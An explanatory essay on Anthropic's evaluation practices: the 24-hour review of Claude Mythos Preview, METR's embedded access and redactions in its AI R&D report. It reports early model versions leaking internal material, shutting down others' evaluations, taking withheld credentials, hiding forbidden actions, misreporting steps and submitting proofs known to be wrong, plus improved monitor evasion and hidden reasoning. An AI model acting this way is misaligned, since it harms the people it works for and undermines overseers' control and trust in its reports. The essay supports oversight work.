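In *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Anthropic's chief executive described how the company compartmentalizes secrets about changes to a model's architecture that make training more efficient. Anthropic calls these changes compute multipliers, because discovering one is like acquiring more computing power. Only people who need to know about a particular multiplier are told about it. Amodei said that only a very small number of people could therefore leak all of them, though a larger number could leak one. He compared the approach to that of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and said Anthropic had introduced it over the previous few months.

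When Anthropic had about 150 people, Amodei told Patel that if 1,000 people at a company all know every secret, "I guarantee you have a leaker", and he guaranteed a spy as well. Some of the secrets were as short as a one-line equation, which an employee could memorize. He also said that if a foreign state made stealing the model weights its top priority, it would succeed.

Amodei also admired Leo Szilard for keeping his early ideas about nuclear energy secret. Partly inspired by him, Amodei had shown only a few people an early paper on why larger models keep improving. But Anthropic's rule keeps such secrets from colleagues on the same project, a practice Szilard objected to.

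Amodei was talking about training methods. He did not describe any compartments for test results or incident records, which reviewers usually need more.

### The 24-hour review of Claude Mythos Preview

Early in the training of Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic saw signs that the model would be much more capable than its predecessors. Until then, staff could use a new version as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. They often used it as an agent, letting it run commands on the company's computers without a person approving each step. According to the *System Card* (2026), Anthropic's public report on the model, the company now worried that a misaligned model could act against it from inside the company's own systems. It therefore held the model back from wide internal use for a 24-hour review, which it had not done with any earlier model.

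During those 24 hours only a small testing group could use the model. Specialists in alignment, security and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. In one, an automated tester put the model through many invented situations. The team repeated this while suppressing the model's internal signs that it recognised a test, in case it was behaving well only because it knew someone was watching. They also replayed a week of real requests that staff had made to coding agents. Security specialists tried to persuade the model to copy out its own weights or steal the company's most important cryptographic keys. Other assessments looked at whether it deliberately did badly on tests of dangerous abilities, and how much it could work out without writing its reasoning down. Research leaders reviewed a combined recommendation before lifting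 the block.

The team found no evidence of consistent hidden goals and recommended going ahead with internal use. The model refused to steal weights or keys even under pressure. However, it was better than its predecessor at completing a secret side task without a monitor noticing, and it could do more reasoning without writing it down. It also sometimes reported steps it hadn't carried out, or submitted mathematical proofs that it knew were wrong. Staff across the company began using it on 24 February.

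### What wider use revealed

The review missed the worst behaviour, which Anthropic reports emerged only later, when the company was monitoring staff use of early versions of the model. The model was usually trying to finish an assigned task, but by reckless means. One early version put internal technical material on a public web page, against the wishes of the employee it was helping. When a researcher asked another version to stop one evaluation, it shut down every user's similar evaluations, despite warnings to be careful. Others obtained login credentials that staff had deliberately withheld.

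In fewer than 1 in 100,000 interactions during internal testing, early versions of the model did something they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide it. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents in internal use, nearly all with early versions. It changed the training several times in response and found no clear cover-ups in the final version. It admits that it did not know how much risk the early versions posed when it first let staff use them.

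Sample size explains part of the failure. If a model misbehaves in 1 of every 100,000 sessions, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is 1 − 0.99999ⁿ. A review of 10,000 sessions would have about a 10% chance of seeing it. For a 95% chance, reviewers would need about 300,000 sessions and a reliable way to recognise the behaviour in all of them.

But more sessions of the same kind might not have helped much. Anthropic was most worried about very long sessions on networked computers, which its automated tester has trouble imitating. The model tended to get around restrictions when it lacked a permission it needed or when a fault blocked its work. Replaying a week of old requests added some variety to the tests but may not have reproduced many of these obstacles. The deadline also encouraged everyone to look for the most blatant failures.

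Extra people don't help if nobody has the job of checking. Seven other people were in or near the room when Louis Slotin's hand slipped at Los Alamos, and none of them was reviewing his experiment. At Anthropic, the staff supplied a huge variety of real tasks, and an automated system searched the records for misbehaviour. The company needed both, but during the 24-hour window the system was searching records of tasks that weren't varied enough.

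The monitoring was imperfect too. METR's *Updates* reported on 26 March, about a month after Mythos Preview went into wide use, that a METR employee had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. The few dozen incidents are therefore better read as a minimum.

Wider use also exposed the company to the danger that the review was meant to prevent. The public web page leaked internal information without the involvement of a disloyal employee. Limiting what each person knows offers little protection if that person gives an agent access to the same files and the agent publishes them. Anthropic thought the risk had been manageable but called the surprise "a concerning precedent". It considered Mythos Preview its best-behaved model so far and probably also its riskiest, because staff gave it harder work and more powerful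 tools, and watched it less closely.

A company could let all its staff use a new model for a couple of weeks on isolated systems where the model can't publish or delete anything important. This would produce more varied evidence than a day with a few testers, at less risk than immediate use by everyone, although a model with no access to anything valuable has fewer chances to misuse it. Anthropic plans to repeat the 24-hour review for future models, to rehearse the tests on an earlier version, and to run more of them inside the tools that staff use.

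People outside the company had to wait longer. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, requires it to discuss risk publicly if it releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in its last risk report. It published that discussion on 7 April, when it announced that a limited group of partners would use the model for cyber defence. By then its staff had been using the model for six weeks. The rule, as the system card quotes it, applies to releases, so Anthropic could reasonably say it published on time. In February it couldn't have described incidents that hadn't happened yet, but it already had the review's findings, including the model's improved ability to evade a monitor, and could have published a short notice about them. Outside researchers might then have suggested tighter limits while the early versions were still in use.

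### Amodei's proposal and the terms for METR

On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. He also proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call for a slowdown, but President Trump and Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, disagreed.

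The companies found it harder to agree on what evaluators could publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, a Reuters story, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, let evaluators publish promptly, and disclose any limits on access. Anthropic announced its terms the next day.

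Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. This encouragement is probably the most valuable part of the arrangement, and it contrasts with Apollo's approved list of contacts at OpenAI.

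METR can't see customer data or legally privileged information. CNA also lists model architecture among the information METR can't see, but an earlier Reuters version, CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, instead lists "certain model architecture details" among the information Anthropic can remove from METR's publications.

The difference matters for the problem that divided OpenAI's researchers. METR needs to read about a new design, even if it can't publish the details, to warn early that the design will make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. Amodei was protecting information about architecture in 2023, so some of Anthropic's own risk assessors may not know much about it either.

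Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can describe these in general terms and say publicly whether it thinks they are justified. Readers still don't get the redacted information, but they can learn that something is missing and what METR thought of the decision, which makes an unreasonable redaction embarrassing for Anthropic.

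### Three tiers of evaluator

METR is the only evaluator with this much access. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, described by CNA.

| Tier | Access | Publication | Named evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact and the evaluator can object publicly | None |
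| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic will then consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, and was talking to Hugging Face.

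Matching access to the size of the task makes sense, since someone checking one chapter doesn't need to read the whole company's messages. The approval rule is harder to defend, because SecureBio is examining one of the most dangerous possible uses of AI and Anthropic could refuse to let it publish an unfavourable review. Some of what SecureBio learns might help a person make a weapon, but Anthropic could address that with a right to redact those details, as it already does in the other two tiers.

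### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compared METR to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell, a director at the security company Suzu Labs, thought the comparison worked against Anthropic. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he pointed out that big banks get teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of practice. Six people with an employee's access also receive as many documents as an employee does, and he expected them to spend most of their time keeping up.

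Krell is right that six people can't check everything, but a small team can still find a lot if it chooses well what to check, as the three investigators at OpenAI did in six days.

Bank examiners differ from METR more in their legal authority than in the size of their teams. A bank can't choose its examiner or send them home, and the regulator can order the bank to change what it does. Anthropic chose METR and could presumably end the arrangement. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it still needs Anthropic's permission to enter the building.

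METR can publish its findings, unlike bank examiners, whose reports on individual banks are generally confidential. This advantage could matter a great deal. Officials withdrew the SRAM-A missile only after its dangers became public, which suggests that an evaluator who can't give orders may still get results by publishing.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers starting in 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). If Anthropic keeps up the pace that METR measured in autumn 2026, by the time the audits start its models will have improved by an amount that used to take more than two years.

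### METR's report on AI-accelerated research

METR published that measurement on 5 November in a report titled *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR wanted to know whether AI was speeding up the development of better AI, because if it was, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone had prepared for them.

The project is a good trial of deep access but not of the October terms. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that the project began well before the arrangement for embedded evaluators and is separate from it. Anthropic also had much more freedom to redact than under the October terms, since it could remove any non-public information.

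From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied test scores for unreleased models, past improvements in training efficiency, computing budgets, staff surveys and records of how much work Anthropic's AI agents did. It also interviewed about 15 key employees, though not about the most sensitive subjects. Anthropic turned down a small number of its requests. According to The Indian Express, METR knew the newest models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and understood that Anthropic used different codenames internally.

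METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. Part of the evidence was an index combining scores from many tests, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the reason for the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), but stressed that this number was very uncertain. On a simple reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 2, AI added 0.8, and without it the pace would have risen only to 1.2. Most of AI's contribution came from assisting human researchers, though METR saw signs that AI would soon do more by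 itself.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees using the most capable internal model gave much higher numbers, saying they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, and one person's speedup isn't the same as the company's. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times faster but leaves the other 45%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged, the whole job takes 0.45 + 0.55/12, or about half the original time, so the company goes only about twice as fast.

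There are also good reasons to doubt the main estimate, because the index relies on tasks that are easy to check, where AI tends to improve fastest, and progress in the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR also acknowledged that it might be underestimating the acceleration if AI was taking over more of the research. It saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible obstacles had changed several times as it received more detailed information. The investigators at OpenAI also changed their view when they got a fuller set of transcripts.

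The evaluators' access led them to findings that Anthropic had not given the public. KSL reports that METR compared the public and private versions of the company's August risk report and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

In April Anthropic decided that Mythos Preview did not cross its threshold for AI that compresses two years of progress into one, though it was less confident than it had been for any earlier model. According to thezvi, by November Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company had already crossed the threshold, based on her reading of the new report and Anthropic's policy.

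Anthropic allowed METR to publish these criticisms, which counts in its favour. But the main finding was not all bad news for a company about to sell shares to the public, since some investors would be pleased that its models were improving twice as fast. Readers therefore need to be able to check for exaggeration as well as concealment.

### What Anthropic redacted

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still say that its conclusions depended on redacted information, and it did, adding a table that showed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were difficult to describe without revealing what they covered.

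McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would reveal commercially sensitive information and give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. His argument is stronger than most arguments for confidentiality. The best evidence that AI research is speeding up may be a description of the methods that speed it up, so publishing it could make the danger worse. That is a reason not to tell everyone, but a much weaker reason to keep the full report from a few more reviewers.

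METR had already applied four criteria for judging redactions in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Scope is how much information the company removed and what kind. Justification is whether the company's stated reasons are sound. The balancing test weighs the company's legitimate interests against society's interest in transparency. Materiality is whether the missing information affects the reviewer's disagreements with the company's claims.

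That earlier report argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. METR found the redactions fairly small and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one where it occurred, so readers could tell that the rest of the text was intact. Anthropic said it made them to prevent misuse and protect commercial secrets. METR agreed that the missing passages fitted these reasons and considered the balance reasonable. The only redacted details material to METR's assessment were how much more computing had gone into Opus 4 and how Opus 4.1 differed from it. METR asked Anthropic to summarise them, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared.

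The November report does worse on these criteria. The justification for the redactions is still plausible, but they are far more extensive, and some of the missing evidence was central to METR's conclusions. Outsiders will also find the balance much harder to judge, because the value of the redacted pages to a competitor is secret. Earlier in the year, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where it said otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. In November, METR told readers they had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

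Readers can still partly check METR's estimate of speed, which rests in part on published index scores and is close to the 1.7 that Anthropic had reported for an earlier model. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it included newer, unreleased models, so readers have to trust scores for models they can't test. They can check much less of the explanation for the speed, because most of the evidence for it is missing. Anthropic also redacted the analysis of possible obstacles, so the forecast for the next 12 months is little more than METR's opinion. It is reasonable to believe that progress sped up, but to be less sure how much of this was due to AI and least sure about what happens next.

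A second opinion would help, particularly since METR's and Anthropic's researchers were both unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, supports journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thinks legislators should want to see the full report. Another evaluator could also read the report under the same confidentiality rules as METR, much as the Drell panel read secret weapons data and published its conclusions. Either way, only a few more people would be able to leak the details.

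The October terms might also produce a more informative report next time. According to UA.News, the permitted redactions are customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture. Staff surveys, interviews and spending on AI agents don't obviously fit any of these categories. To withhold similar evidence again, Anthropic would have to interpret the categories very broadly, and METR would be free to say so.
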